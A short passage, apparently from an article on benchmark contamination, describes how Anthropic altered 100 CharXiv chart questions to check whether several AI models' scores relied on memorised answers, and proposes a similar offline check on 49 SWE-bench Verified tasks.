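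Anthropic used this approach on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. It altered 100 questions so that the correct answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, so memory of the original answers can't have contributed much to their CharXiv scores. The same experiment, run without network access on the 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests enforce a particular implementation, would give a direct estimate of how many of the new passes depend on memory.
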